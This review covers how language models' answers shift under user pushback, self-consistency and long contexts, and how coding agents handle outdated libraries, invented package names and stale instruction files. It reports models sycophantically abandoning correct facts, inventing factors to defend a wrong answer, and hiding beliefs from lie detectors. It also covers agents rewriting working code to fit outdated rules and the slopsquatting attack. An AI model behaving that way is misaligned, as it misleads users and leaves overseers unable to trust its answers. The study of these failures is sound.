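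Either way, a monitor that relied on the earlier kind of probe would have classified Gemma's false answers about chakras as factual. The same uncertainty applies to the probes that classified implanted facts as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Every detector that used internal vectors or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Only a judge that read the models' thinking remained accurate, at 82%, partly because Cooney had used the same thinking to verify what the models believed.

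## How answers change under challenge and over long conversations

As a conversation goes on, the context fills up with the user's opinions and the model's own replies. Both can change later answers, although the weights stay the same. They do so through three separate pulls:

- Agreement with the user: a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers Canberra. The user writes, "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney", and the model apologizes and says Sydney.
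- Consistency with its own earlier statements: a user asks whether 9,677 is a prime number, and the model wrongly says no. Asked for the factors, it gives 13 and 745, whose product is 9,685.
- Drift as context accumulates: a model gives its view on gun control, then reads several long books by conservative authors. When the user asks again, its view has moved, although nobody argued with it.

A model that has named Canberra as Australia's capital cannot both stay consistent with that answer and agree with a user who insists on Sydney. Jeripity Venkata found that several models were less likely to adopt a false statement from a "new source" once they had committed to an answer. Yet models often give way to a user who keeps disagreeing without citing a source. These results come from different experiments, so they don't prove that models give more weight to a person than to a document, but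 apologising to the user does fit the role of a helpful assistant. If the model's first answer is wrong, the user's objection helps correct an error that self-consistency would preserve.

### Giving way to the user

Researchers call excessive agreement with the user sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants for this behavior. In one test, the assistant answered a factual question and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to post-training, which often uses a preference model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. In the data they examined, people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. People and preference models sometimes chose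 a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

In *Are You Sure?*, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2023) tested ten models on seven classification tasks. In their FlipFlop experiment, the model classifies an item, the user questions the answer without giving a reason, and the model gives a final answer. On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time and accuracy fell by 17%. Accuracy fell less than the share of changed answers because some changes corrected errors. Training can create the habit of changing answers when challenged, but fine-tuning one model on synthetic challenges reduced its accuracy drop by about 60%.

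Newer models still abandon correct answers when challenged. UNESCO and University College London released a study of AI and climate information at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes how the researchers disputed answers that 15 models had got right, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by fabricating evidence. Every model gave up correct answers, and some endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. According to Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, the models explained established climate facts correctly 88–96% of the time, so lack of knowledge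 doesn't explain the drop.

About 80% of the concessions came at the first sign of disagreement. This is a share of the answers that models conceded, not of all the answers that users disputed. If each lost point of accuracy corresponds to one conceded answer, the first disagreement lowered accuracy by about 25 to 28 points, and all the later pressure lowered it by only about 6 or 7 more. The first disagreement contains no evidence, so most of the loss can't have come from weighing evidence badly. The researchers tried fabricated evidence only on answers that had survived the easier challenges, so the figures don't show that it is weak.

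*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* shows how much this pattern varies. It covers 19,075 persuasive conversations with six smaller or older models and records the turn at which each model changed its answer.

| Model | Never changed its answer | Changed at the first turn, as a share of all changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 19.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 53.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 31% | 67.2% |
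| Qwen 2.5-72B | 30% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 17% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9% | 82.5% |

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), the two Qwen models kept their answers about equally often despite their different sizes, so there is little sign that size alone protects a model. GPT-4o-mini was the only one of the six models for which later challenges changed more answers than the first challenge did.

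The University of Arizona's *Study*, a news release from September 2026, describes long conversations with seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1. When the conversation contained repeated false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. All seven did worse on obscure topics, which is consistent with the effects of fame on context-memory conflicts. Some models also alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, a failure the researchers named "reverberation". A single question at the end of such a conversation would be misleading, because the result would depend on when the tester asked it.

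Two of the Arizona results are less clear than they look. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model, mostly because the researchers couldn't reliably interpret its sarcastic replies. Four models corrected their errors every time they got a second chance, but a model that backs down whenever someone questions it would do the same. Showing good judgement would also require testing whether the models keep their correct answers when given the same chance to change them.

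Rankings of models also depend on the test. Ashique KhudaBukhsh of the Rochester Institute of Technology reports in Stuff (2026) that Claude was the most resistant to falsehoods about films and novels, with Gemini and DeepSeek well behind. But *Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?* (jbarnes850, 2026) cites a benchmark in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 82 points of accuracy when told "You are wrong!"

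Sycophancy extends to questions without a factual answer. The Decoder describes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* that compared how often people and eleven models approved of what a user had done. People approved in 39% of cases, and the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher.

### Snowballing errors

A model can also make an answer worse without any pressure from the user. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Muru Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given university, or whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and explained afterwards.

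Checking whether 9,677 is prime takes many steps, but the model has to choose its first word before writing any of them, so that word is often a guess. Once "No" is in the context, the most likely continuation is an explanation of why the number isn't prime. The model then makes up factors for a number that is in fact prime.

Zhang and colleagues asked the same model about each of these supporting claims in a new conversation, for example whether 13 divides 9,677. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

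This test separates recall from consistency unusually well because the weights are the same in both conversations. If the model made the claim because its weights held a false fact, it should make the same mistake when asked separately. If it rejects the claim instead, the weights already held what it needed to do so, and the difference must come from the context. Sycophancy can't explain the difference, because no user had expressed a view. The only misleading text was the model's own answer, whereas in the Poland prompt an experimenter had planted a false sentence. The test also works on closed models, since it needs only their output.

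The comparison is imperfect because checking a proposed factor is easier than finding one, and a model that tended to answer no to every divisibility question would appear to identify all its errors. Mixing in true claims would expose such a bias. The prime number questions also test calculation more than recall, so the senator questions are more relevant to stored facts. GPT-4 did not identify 13% of its false claims as false, some of which may have come from ordinary gaps in its knowledge.

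### Tasks spread over several turns

An early guess can also spoil a longer task. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces they call shards. One of their examples asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the melting rate comes in the last shard. A model that answers before then will get 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. Once melting is included, Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. The model then has to abandon its earlier answer.

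A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. Average performance was 90% with the full instruction and 65% with the split one. The abstract gives the average drop as 39%, which is larger than these two averages imply. Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations. With the split instruction, the program scored every attempt and ended the conversation at the first correct one, so the models could try several times, which should have helped them.

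Laban and colleagues divide the loss into a small drop in aptitude (a model's performance in its best runs) and a large rise in unreliability (the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction). The models often made assumptions about missing details, offered a complete solution too early and then relied on it too much. The researchers expect larger losses in practice because many real users are less cooperative than the simulated user, who always supplies every detail.

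To check whether the rewording was at fault, they also gave the models all the shards at once as a bulleted list. In another version, the conversation ran as before, but the user restated every shard in a final message. This recovered only part of the loss. The final message contained all the information in the list, so the remaining loss must come largely from the earlier conversation, including the model's own failed attempts.

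Other researchers agree that the ability survives but explain the loss differently. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to models failing to work out what the user wants from incomplete messages. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer a split task as they would the complete one. Each model acted as its own teacher, and the teacher saw the whole task at once. The trained models reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance. They learned this without a stronger teacher, so they must already have been able to do most of the tasks.

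More recent models show the same loss on some tasks. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), spreading a task over several turns lowered accuracy by 36.3 points on average across eight models. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 maintained at least 85% accuracy on code in every multi-turn condition. Accuracy fell more on database queries, actions and maths.

The experiment also included users who proposed a change to the task and then accepted or rejected it. Multi-turn accuracy fell by a further 5.6 points when the user accepted the change and by 8.1 points when the user rejected it. The drops were almost the same, 5.7 and 7.5 points, when the whole exchange appeared in a single message. The models therefore seem to have trouble working out which statements still apply, regardless of the number of turns. A rejected proposal stays in the context, where attention heads can still copy from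 it.

### Drift without an argument

A model's answers can also change when no message disputes them. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked models the same questions before and after one of four activities. In two of the activities, another model spent ten rounds trying to change the tested model's answers, either in a debate or with a chosen persuasion technique. The questions for these two activities covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raise safety issues. In the other two, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched them online, before answering 51 political survey questions again. The table gives the percentage of stated views that changed.

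| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |

Some answers would change if a researcher asked the same question twice. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers to the political questions after online research, which suggests that such changes are rare for that model on those questions. The 13.5% it changed after reading is therefore probably a real effect. Research may have had less influence because the research program took short excerpts and summaries from the web instead of whole books.

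In the persuasive conversations, models' stated views changed early, while their behaviour, such as which tool they chose for a task, kept changing as the conversation went on. Stated views and behaviour didn't always match. After debates, Claude changed 24.9% of its stated views and 40.0% of the actions it chose.

Geng and colleagues tested whether particular sentences caused the drift after reading. Masking up to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey question did not consistently reduce it. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers after reading the full text and between 83.3% and 90.0% with sentences masked. The researchers conclude that the general framing of the text matters more than specific information. But the ten most relevant sentences on their own changed 76.7% of Grok 4's answers, and the top fifty changed 90.0%. For this model, either a few relevant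 sentences or the rest of the text without them could produce most of the drift.

These experiments are about opinions, so a change isn't necessarily an error, and the results can't show that long contexts weaken factual recall. Some of GPT-5's changes may have been improvements from a developer's point of view, since Claude often refused the unsafe requests and persuaded its partner that they were harmful.

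### When changing an answer is correct

A model that never changed its answers would be useless for correcting mistakes. Whether it should change one depends on how likely the answer was to be right and on how much the objection reveals. By Bayes' rule,

P(right | objection) = p·r ÷ (p·r + (1 − p)·w)

Here p is the probability before the objection that the answer is right, r is the chance that a user disputes a right answer, and w is the chance that a user disputes a wrong one. Suppose users dispute 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. An answer that was 90% likely to be right is still 64% likely to be right after an objection, so the model should keep it but express more doubt. An answer that was 60% likely to be right drops to 23%, so the model should reconsider it.

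In the FlipFlop experiment, the challenge follows every answer, right or wrong, so r = w and the objection should not change the probability that the answer is right. The UNESCO researchers disputed only correct answers, so every concession was a mistake. A model can't detect that it is in such a test. If it has learned from ordinary conversations, where people object more often to wrong answers, some loss of confidence is reasonable, but abandoning a well-established fact at the first objection is not. jbarnes850 criticizes several benchmarks for never including an objection that the model ought to accept. Conflict tests that contain only false documents have the same flaw.

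*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that results like Sharma's make it unsafe to treat a model's first answer as a settled belief, but don't show that changing it was irrational. The experiments don't establish what else the model believed, what it took the objection to be evidence of, or whether its replies reported its beliefs faithfully. *BeliefShift* (2026) distinguishes revision, which new evidence causes, from drift, which occurs without such evidence.

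A user who says the same thing three times supplies hardly more evidence than one who says it once. To discount the repeats, a model would have to keep track of how much independent support each answer has. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters and proposes that they make a new estimate from the text they attend to each time they answer, rather than keeping track of this support.

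If one coin has come up heads in 2 of 3 tosses and another in 20 of 30, the best simple estimate of the chance of heads is 67% for both. After one more tail, the estimate should fall to 50% for the first coin but only to 65% for the second. In the experiments, a model given a summary of the evidence tended to use the proportion and ignore the amount of evidence. When it first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, its answer depended on the total it had written. Two models can therefore give the same answer with the same apparent confidence but react very differently to the next objection.

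Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, built a test in which the right reaction is always known. In one of its two tasks, the model must work out a hidden rule for triples of numbers and list the candidate rules that still fit the evidence. In a simplified version, the candidates could be that the numbers ascend, that their sum is over 10, and that their range is at most 5.

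1. The triple (4, 5, 6) follows the rule. All three candidates remain.
2. The triple (1, 7, 8) follows it too. Its range is 7, which rules out the limit on range.
3. The triple (9, 3, 1) doesn't follow it. Its sum is 13, which rules out the sum, so only the ascending rule remains.
4. A correction states that (9, 3, 1) does follow the rule after all. The ascending rule is now impossible, and the model has to bring back the sum.

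Because the rules are invented, the model can't answer from stored facts, and a program can calculate the correct list after every turn. Xu and colleagues distinguish three failures. In a failed stay, the correct list is unchanged but the model gives a different one. In a failed update, the correct list changes but the model doesn't give the new one. In a failed isolation, the model answers correctly without irrelevant text in the conversation but incorrectly with it. The table gives the failure rates of Qwen3.5-9B on the rule task.

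| Version of the model | Failed stay | Failed update | Failed isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| Told to track the evidence | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| Trained on the rule task | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% |
| Trained on the circuit task | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% |

A case counts as a failure in these rates if the model fails in any of three attempts. If the attempts were independent, 47.0% would correspond to a failure rate of about 19% per attempt, and 83.7% to about 45%. In a small pilot with irrelevant text, GPT-5.2 made errors on 20.0% of cases and Qwen3.5-Plus on 46.7%.

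Instructions barely helped, but training did. The reward was the number of rules that appeared on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appeared on either. A model that listed the ascending rule and the sum when only the sum was correct would score 1/2. Training on faulty circuits also improved results on number rules, and training without irrelevant text still made models better at ignoring it. Xu and colleagues therefore made the model both firmer and more flexible, which shows that a model can gain one of these qualities without losing the other.

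### Asking again in a fresh context

Users can check a doubtful claim from a long conversation with the method of the snowballing experiment, by asking about it neutrally in a new conversation and leaving out their own opinion and the model's earlier answer. Asking several times helps, because a single reply may be due to chance.

| Replies in new conversations | What they suggest about the original answer |
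|---|---|
| The same as the original | The model gives this answer without the conversation. It may still be false. |
| Consistent, but different from the original | Something in the conversation changed the answer. |
| Different each time | Stored knowledge is weak, and the original answer may have been a guess. |

A consistent difference doesn't show which answer is right. The long conversation may have contained a newer document, in which case the answer given there is better. The difference also doesn't show which of the three pulls caused it. To test this, a researcher can remove the user's objections from one copy of the transcript and the model's earlier answers from another, then ask the final question in each. If the answer recovers only when the objections are removed, the model was agreeing with the user, and if it recovers when the model's earlier answers are removed, the model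 was staying consistent with them.

Restarting unfinished work with an empty context loses too much. Laban and colleagues' bulleted list suggests that it is better to restart with a single message that contains the requirements and evidence but omits abandoned proposals and failed attempts. Asking the model to review its errors within the same conversation works less well because the old text stays in the context. When Lampinen and colleagues added such a review to the chakras conversation, it only partly reversed the changes inside Gemma.

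A new conversation still has context. The wording of the question can favour one source over the other, as it did for Qwen3-14B. Some assistants also have a memory feature that, when on, carries over text from earlier sessions, so the user's old opinions may be in the context before the first question.

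## Consequences for software design and code

A model's stored knowledge of a software library, a collection of ready-made functions that programs call, goes out of date when the library's developers rename, change or remove functions. The model can then spread a mistake by staying consistent with the context. If an early file calls a function that doesn't exist, later files can match that file and still not work.

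A user can leave such a mistake behind in a chat by starting a new conversation. In a software project, the mistake is saved in a file, and the model reads it again the next time it works on the project. But code offers a check that most subjects lack, because a call to a missing function produces an error message if the line runs.

### A removed function

The Python library SciPy used to have a function, `scipy.histogram`, that counted how many values fell into each of a series of ranges. SciPy's developers removed it, and programs should now call NumPy's `numpy.histogram` instead. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this change as an example of the updates they tested models on in *When LLMs Lag Behind*.

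Suppose a user asks for a program that summarizes delivery times. A model that answers from memory may write

`counts, edges = scipy.histogram(times, bins=10)`

which works with an old release of SciPy and stops with an error on a new one. If the prompt includes a notice of the removal, the model should write `numpy.histogram(times, bins=10)` instead. It has probably memorized that function too, since `numpy.histogram` existed long before the removal. All the model lacks is the fact that the old name has gone, so this is an easy case.

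Suppose the model misses the notice and puts the old call inside a function named `delivery_histogram`, in the project's first file. The second file imports `delivery_histogram` and draws a chart. The third file tests the chart but replaces `delivery_histogram` with fixed numbers, as programmers often do to keep tests fast. The files are consistent with one another, and the test passes because the faulty line never runs. When the user later asks for another chart, the model finds `scipy.histogram` in the existing code and copies it. Names in code repeat exactly, which makes them easy for induction heads to copy, and matching the existing code is normally good practice.

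This mistake is easy to fix because every file goes through one function. If the model had called `scipy.histogram` directly in 20 places, it would have to find them all. If it had planned the program around a function that never existed and has no substitute, the design would have to change.

### Following a notice about a change

Ashik and colleagues collected 270 updates to eight Python libraries, all from releases after December 2023. The updates removed or deprecated 45 functions (deprecated means the developers advise against using them), modified 128 and added 97. The researchers tested 11 models whose training data ended before those releases. These were GPT-4o mini and ten open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, all much less capable than today's models.

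Each model had to write a short example of the updated function. Some prompts contained only a brief notice of the change, and others added the function's full documentation. GPT-5 mini judged whether the code made at least some use of the update, which the paper calls adoption. A program then used the right version of the library to run the code that had adopted the update.

| Prompt | Adopted the update | Ran, among those that adopted it | Adopted it and ran, among all answers |
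|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Notice and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |
| The same, with reasoning and a self-check | 95% | 74% | 67% |

The last column pools all the answers in the paper's tables, while the other two are averages that give the three kinds of update equal weight. The 11% improvement from the reasoning prompts reported in the abstract is relative, and corresponds to a rise of 7.5 percentage points, from 66.36% to about 74%. Most of that gain came from asking the model to check its code against the documentation after writing it, rather than to reason beforehand.

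Modified functions were the hardest for models to handle. With documentation, 58.19% of the code that adopted these updates ran. When a function is removed, the model can copy the new name, but a modified function keeps its familiar name and changes only a parameter, so the old pattern still looks right. For CodeLlama-13B, adding documentation even lowered the share of working code for modified functions, from 41.90% to 14.29%.

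The researchers also classified the failures that remained under the best prompt. Among 195 answers that didn't adopt the update, 42.1% ignored it completely, 16.4% used the old function and 12.3% mixed old and new. When asked for an example of the new function `numpy.unique_values`, GPT-4o mini used the older `numpy.unique` and named a variable `unique_values`. Among 781 answers that adopted the update but didn't run, 26.6% passed the wrong parameters and 16% relied on behaviour that the function doesn't have, but 47.9% failed for reasons unrelated to the update, such as syntax errors.

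The low rates therefore reflect more than a conflict with memory. Nearly half of the code that adopted the update but failed to run reflects weak programming, which newer models have largely overcome. New functions have no older version to conflict with, and the researchers didn't test whether each model knew the old versions of the changed functions. Running without an error is also a low standard, because the code may still compute the wrong result.

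### When the notice is only background

Models follow such notices much less when they are solving some other problem. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve small Python problems. A program picked out a function or operator that the model had used, such as `sorted`. The researchers then gave the model the same problem with a false notice that Python had removed or renamed that function or operator. They also ran ordinary question-answering tests with false statements about capitals and Olympic winners. The table shows how often the models went along with the context.

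| False statement | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: a function no longer exists | 5.1% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| Code: a function has a new name | 1.9% | 9.4% | 25.7% |
| Code: an operator no longer exists | 5.3% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| Question: a capital city | 47.7% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Question: an Olympic winner | 100% | 95.2% | 76.7% |

In code, all three models mostly kept to the habits they learned in training. Ashik and colleagues found that models adopted updates far more often, probably because the researchers asked for an example of the updated function, which made its name central to the task. In Bae's experiment, the notice restricts how the model may solve a different problem. Real programming is usually closer to Bae's setup, since users ask for a feature and rarely for a demonstration of one function.

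Larger models followed the context more in code but less in question answering. One likely reason is that following the context takes more skill in code. A model can follow a false statement about a capital by copying a name, but to follow a notice that `sorted` is unavailable, it has to find another way to sort a list, which the smallest model may not be able to do. The share of answers that avoided the missing function and also passed the problem's tests rose from 1.3% at 1 billion parameters to 14.1% at 8 billion.

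Stored knowledge also affects the two tasks differently. A larger model has learned the true capital more strongly, and this competes directly with the false one. It has also learned `sorted` more strongly, but it has learned more alternatives too. The wording may also matter, because a notice that programs can't call a function works as an instruction, while a sentence about a capital is a claim. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same notice to two groups of models, then asking one group to name a function that still works and the other to write the whole program. If skill is the main reason, the advantage of larger models should shrink when they only have to name a function.

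Bae and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict from the residual stream whether an answer came from memory or from the context. A probe trained on question answering and tested on code reached 80.65% accuracy at layer 20 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 56% to 73% at layers 18, 19 and 21, and near chance (50%) at the other 28. The result at the best layer therefore overstates how well the signal transfers. The code data also contained 234 prompts with a conflict and 234 without, so a probe could have scored well by detecting the notice rather than the source of the answer.

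Steering the 8-billion-parameter model's code with this probe had little effect. It moved 25% of eligible answers towards memory but only 9.2% towards the context, the direction a developer using a new library would usually want.

### Choosing between remembered versions

A model may also have memorized several versions of a library and recall the wrong one. According to a summary by Ashik and colleagues, earlier work by Chong Wang and colleagues found that models used deprecated functions 25–38% of the time across eight Python libraries. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) attributes those results mainly to the age of the training data.

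*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah et al., 2025) tests this problem with 328 Python tasks on 26 libraries. Each prompt names the library version to use. The researchers mostly chose versions old enough to be in the training data, so a model should have seen the right answer and has to pick it out from the answers for other versions. One prompt asks for a violin plot in Seaborn 0.13.0 with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5. GPT-4o mini wrote `bw=1.5`, but that version had replaced `bw` with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

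The best models of the time solved 48–51% of the tasks. Adding documentation raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%. Asking models to reason step by step gave mixed results and lowered o1's score from 51.2% to 41.2%.

Error messages helped more. When a model's first attempt failed, it received the error from one visible test and could try again. The result was then scored with hidden tests. GPT-4.1's score on the hidden tests rose from 48.5% to 63.4%, while its score on the visible tests rose from 49.1% to 76.8%. The gap between the two therefore widened from 0.6 to 13.4 points, and it widened in every other model tested this way. An error message identifies one mistake, which a model can fix without correctly recalling the rest of the version.

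Some projects need an older version of a library or framework. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes an agent, a model that can search, edit files and run commands, working on a project that needs old releases of the web framework Django. The agent assumed that a newer Django setting was available without checking which release was installed, and searched the web for evidence about that setting. Such a search can return true information that is useless for the project.

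### Packages that do not exist

Programmers install libraries as packages from public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that recalls no suitable package may make up a plausible name, and an attacker can publish a package under that name and wait for someone to install it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the term for this attack, "slopsquatting".

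Joseph Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open models 21.7%, for a total of 205,474 different invented names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked the names against the live registries. The rates were 3.6–5.0%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%, within the commercial models' range.

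All five models invented the same 104 package names. Over half of these differ from a real package's name by one character. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same misleading patterns from similar training text, such as tutorials that refer to a package informally. Asking a second company's model to confirm a package name is therefore a weak check.

Some package names that look invented are correct in code. Python programmers install the imaging library as Pillow but import it as `PIL`. Churilov's earlier versions counted such import names as errors, and correcting this and other mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. But confusing the two kinds of name becomes dangerous if a model tells the user to install `pil`. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that half of the names its detector flagged as invented, including `pil`, already existed on PyPI as poor-quality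 lookalikes of well-known projects.

Churilov found that someone had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months. One of these packages contained malware. Models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it. The models had no tools in these tests. *YUL* (2026) adds a check to a coding agent. The check looks up each package before the agent can save it to the project's list, and blocks any that is missing or out of date. This stops purely invented names, but a lookalike that exists would pass, and requiring every package to be up to date would hinder a project like the one with old Django.

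Running the program is the wrong way to test a package name, because installing a malicious package may already run the attacker's code. It is a safer way to catch a call to a missing function, which does little harm and produces an error message.

### Agents that read the installed code

An agent can open the installed library and run the project's tests, so it doesn't have to rely on memory or on a notice. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) presents a system that treats generated code as provisional until it has compiled and a separate step has checked it against the documentation.

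In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) recorded how often agents make such checks. They turned 203 real upgrades from public projects into tasks in which the agent must install a new package version and repair whatever breaks. Each task has hidden tests that pass with both the upgrade and the original developers' repair, but fail with either one alone. The failure with the repair alone shows that the task depends on the new version. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 203, for six of the ten combinations of agent program and model.

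| Agent program and model | Read installed library code | Ran tests or a build | Looked up documentation | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI, GPT-5.5 | 151 | 169 | 18 | 100 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 172 | 189 | 97 | 99 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.5 | 155 | 161 | 72 | 81 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.5 | 178 | 193 | 47 | 70 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 180 | 186 | 79 | 84 |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 135 | 197 | 120 | 57 |

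The agents usually consulted the installed code, which is the most reliable source on the version in use. Yet the best combination of program and model solved only 49.3% of the tasks, and 65 tasks were not solved by any combination. Among the four programs that used GPT-5.5, Claude Code read the library and ran tests most often but solved the fewest tasks. This shows that reading the right source and running the code aren't enough, but not that testing is useless, since an agent may run more tests because it is struggling. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

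### Errors that tests miss

Three models labelled the 1,262 failed attempts in this study, often giving an attempt more than one label. The most common label, applied to 36.5% of failures, was incomplete migration, where the agent updated some of the affected code and missed the rest. In one project, a new version of a GitLab library changed identification numbers from the integer type `int` to `int64`. Two agents correctly updated the code that called the library but left a helper function that converted the numbers back to `int`.

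In 31.5% of failures, the code ran but behaved wrongly. For example, after an upgrade, the query engine Gremlin raises an error when a program adds 1 to the largest number that a certain type can hold. Two agents wrote extra code to preserve the old behaviour, and the hidden tests rejected it. The project's own test still expected the old result, so running it would have encouraged the wrong repair. Tests in the context can be as out of date as a model's memory. Preserving the old behaviour was partly defensible, since the agents were told only to upgrade the package and a user might want the program to behave as before. However, the library's upgrade guide described the change.

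Luo and colleagues then gave agents a short checklist: read the documentation for the exact version, search the whole project for old uses, and test after the last edit. Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 solved 115 tasks, up from 100, and Codex solved 105, up from 99. The original results come from a single attempt per task, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Checks can also miss such errors in practice. Luo and colleagues cite a September 2026 report in which Spotify described an automated upgrade that passed existing safety checks but failed after release, affecting users.

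### Keeping to a design

Passing tests is also weak evidence that code follows a design. A team may want all database access to go through one module, or all amounts of money in whole cents, and code that breaks such a rule can still work. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reviews several studies of this problem. In one, the share of tests that agents passed fell by an average of 27 percentage points when structural rules were added to a task. In another, agents' code lost its structure faster than people's code during long tasks. But a study of Java projects found no change in the number of structural flaws after the projects adopted agents.

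*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents follow rules through long sessions. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent builds a program over 5 to 10 user messages. A policy file sets some rules at the start, and the user adds or replaces others along the way. The rules cover things like naming, file locations and the order of work, with about 13 to check at each turn. GLM-5.2 did best of the 11 models, following 80.4% of the rules on average.

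That model kept every rule in only 12.7% of turns, which is less bad than it sounds, because an agent with an independent 80.4% chance of keeping each of 13 rules would keep all of them only about 6% of the time. The decline over the session is more informative. Between the first two turns and the last two, the share of rules kept fell from 82.4% to 76.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 81.6% to 58.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents rarely broke rules about file locations, which they only have to satisfy once. They had much more trouble with naming and programming style, which have to stay the same across the whole project.

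Many of these lapses were hard to notice because the software still worked. With Claude Opus 4.6, 98% of the final projects ran and 90.2% of the required functions worked, but the model had followed only 78.6% of the rules over the session.

Rules that replaced earlier ones were harder for models to follow than new ones, probably because the old rule stays in the context, as rejected proposals do in ordinary conversations. Over time, models followed rules in the policy file more reliably than rules in the user's messages. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend putting important rules in the file.

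### When the instructions are out of date

The influence of such files becomes a problem when nobody updates them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, made 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` for messages in a project that had moved to a logging system. They asked Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol, both recent models, to add a feature.

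The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway, so it had noticed the evidence and given it less weight. Codex rewrote working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, which broke the project's original tests in 17 of them. The tests passed in every other run, even when new code clashed with the rest of the project.

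Here both sources are in the context, so stored knowledge has little to do with the outcome. Xu and Wu attribute it to how the two sources arrive, the file as an instruction from the agent program and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The same ranking could help explain why models keep following the rules in a policy file through a long session.

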